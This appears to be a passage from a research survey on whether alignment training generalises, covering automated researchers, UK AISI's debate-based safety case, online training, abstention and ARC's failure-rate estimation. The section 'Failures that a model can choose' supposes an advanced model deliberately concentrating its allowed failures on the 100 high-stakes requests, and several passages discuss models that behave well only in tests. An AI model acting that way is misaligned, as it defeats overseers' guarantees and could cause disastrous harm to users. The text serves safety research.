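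*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that developed training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These shifts are to new tests of failures that researchers can already measure, so success on them is weaker evidence that the methods would work against failures nobody has yet described.

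Lindsey is less optimistic overall, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many data sets and report that the effects of some carried over much better than others. Their best methods transferred broadly, but they had to run tests to find out which ones did.

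### Failures that a model can choose

The alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, wants to use theorems in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Its first example is debate, a training game designed so that honest and accurate answers win. The safety case needs four claims:

- Training has taught the models to play the game well.
- The game rewards correct answers.
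- The models' behaviour stays similar in deployment.
- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

UK AISI expects that even if theorists solve the known problems with debate, learning theory will guarantee success in only a fraction 1 − ε of cases. The usual theory treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data distribution. In the worst case for safety, an advanced model can control where those failures occur.

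Suppose a guarantee limits a model's failure rate to ε = 0.1 per cent, and the model handles a million requests, including 100 where a single failure could be disastrous. If failures are random, the expected number among those 100 requests is 0.1. If the model deliberately fails on all 100 and on no others, its overall failure rate is 0.01 per cent, a tenth of what the guarantee allows. The result is the same if the failures are concentrated there unintentionally, for example because the training data lacked similar examples.

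The developer could reduce ε, but this would take many more examples. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent among the important requests, wherever failures occur, the overall ε would have to be one in ten million. The i.i.d. bound for finite classes then requires 10,000 times as many examples. A separate guarantee for important requests would need far fewer, but the developer would have to identify those requests in advance and sample them in training.

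UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research questions, therefore asks whether designers can limit what a system can do in the ε cases, and whether theory can bound the harm its mistakes could cause. The institute's alignment team also suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response is decisive. These are open problems, and the team says it is far from having a safety case based on such guarantees.

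### Training during deployment

Developers can also continue training on situations that arise in real use. This online training removes much of the original shift between training and deployment. Once someone observes and corrects a failure in real use, a rule that behaves well only in tests no longer fits the training data. UK AISI expects online training to prevent dishonesty caused by the shift if the developer has an appropriate reward model, a program that scores the model's answers.

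Online training guarantees only a regret bound, which permits individual mistakes, so it does not prevent the first failure. It also cannot correct an error that neither the reward model nor a person recognises. UK AISI asks whether similar methods could work on candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. If so, an action recognised as a mistake would be rejected before it could cause an accident.

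Abstention could also prevent some of these mistakes, but the institute points out that abstaining keeps the model's responses to difficult inputs out of the training data. It asks whether a model can abstain in unsafe or uncertain cases while its overseer still learns as much as possible and total regret remains bounded. Another question is whether AI systems contain enough information for developers to construct the situations in which the systems would behave badly. Training on those situations could bring the training distribution closer to the deployment distribution.

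### Estimating failures that nobody has observed

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in a million inputs, developers must run about three million tests without a failure, using inputs that resemble those in deployment. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to estimate such rates without waiting for failures to occur. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the intended procedure. Developers would detect structure in the model as it forms during training and use it to improve an estimator of the model's behaviour. They would combine the estimator with a description of the relevant inputs to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, then train the model to reduce that probability.

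Winer presents this as a hope and lists the tools ARC would still need. If the procedure worked, it could in principle distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in tests, because it would examine the learned algorithm and not just its outputs. It would still require a description of the deployment inputs, and an estimate based on the wrong description could miss situations where the model fails.
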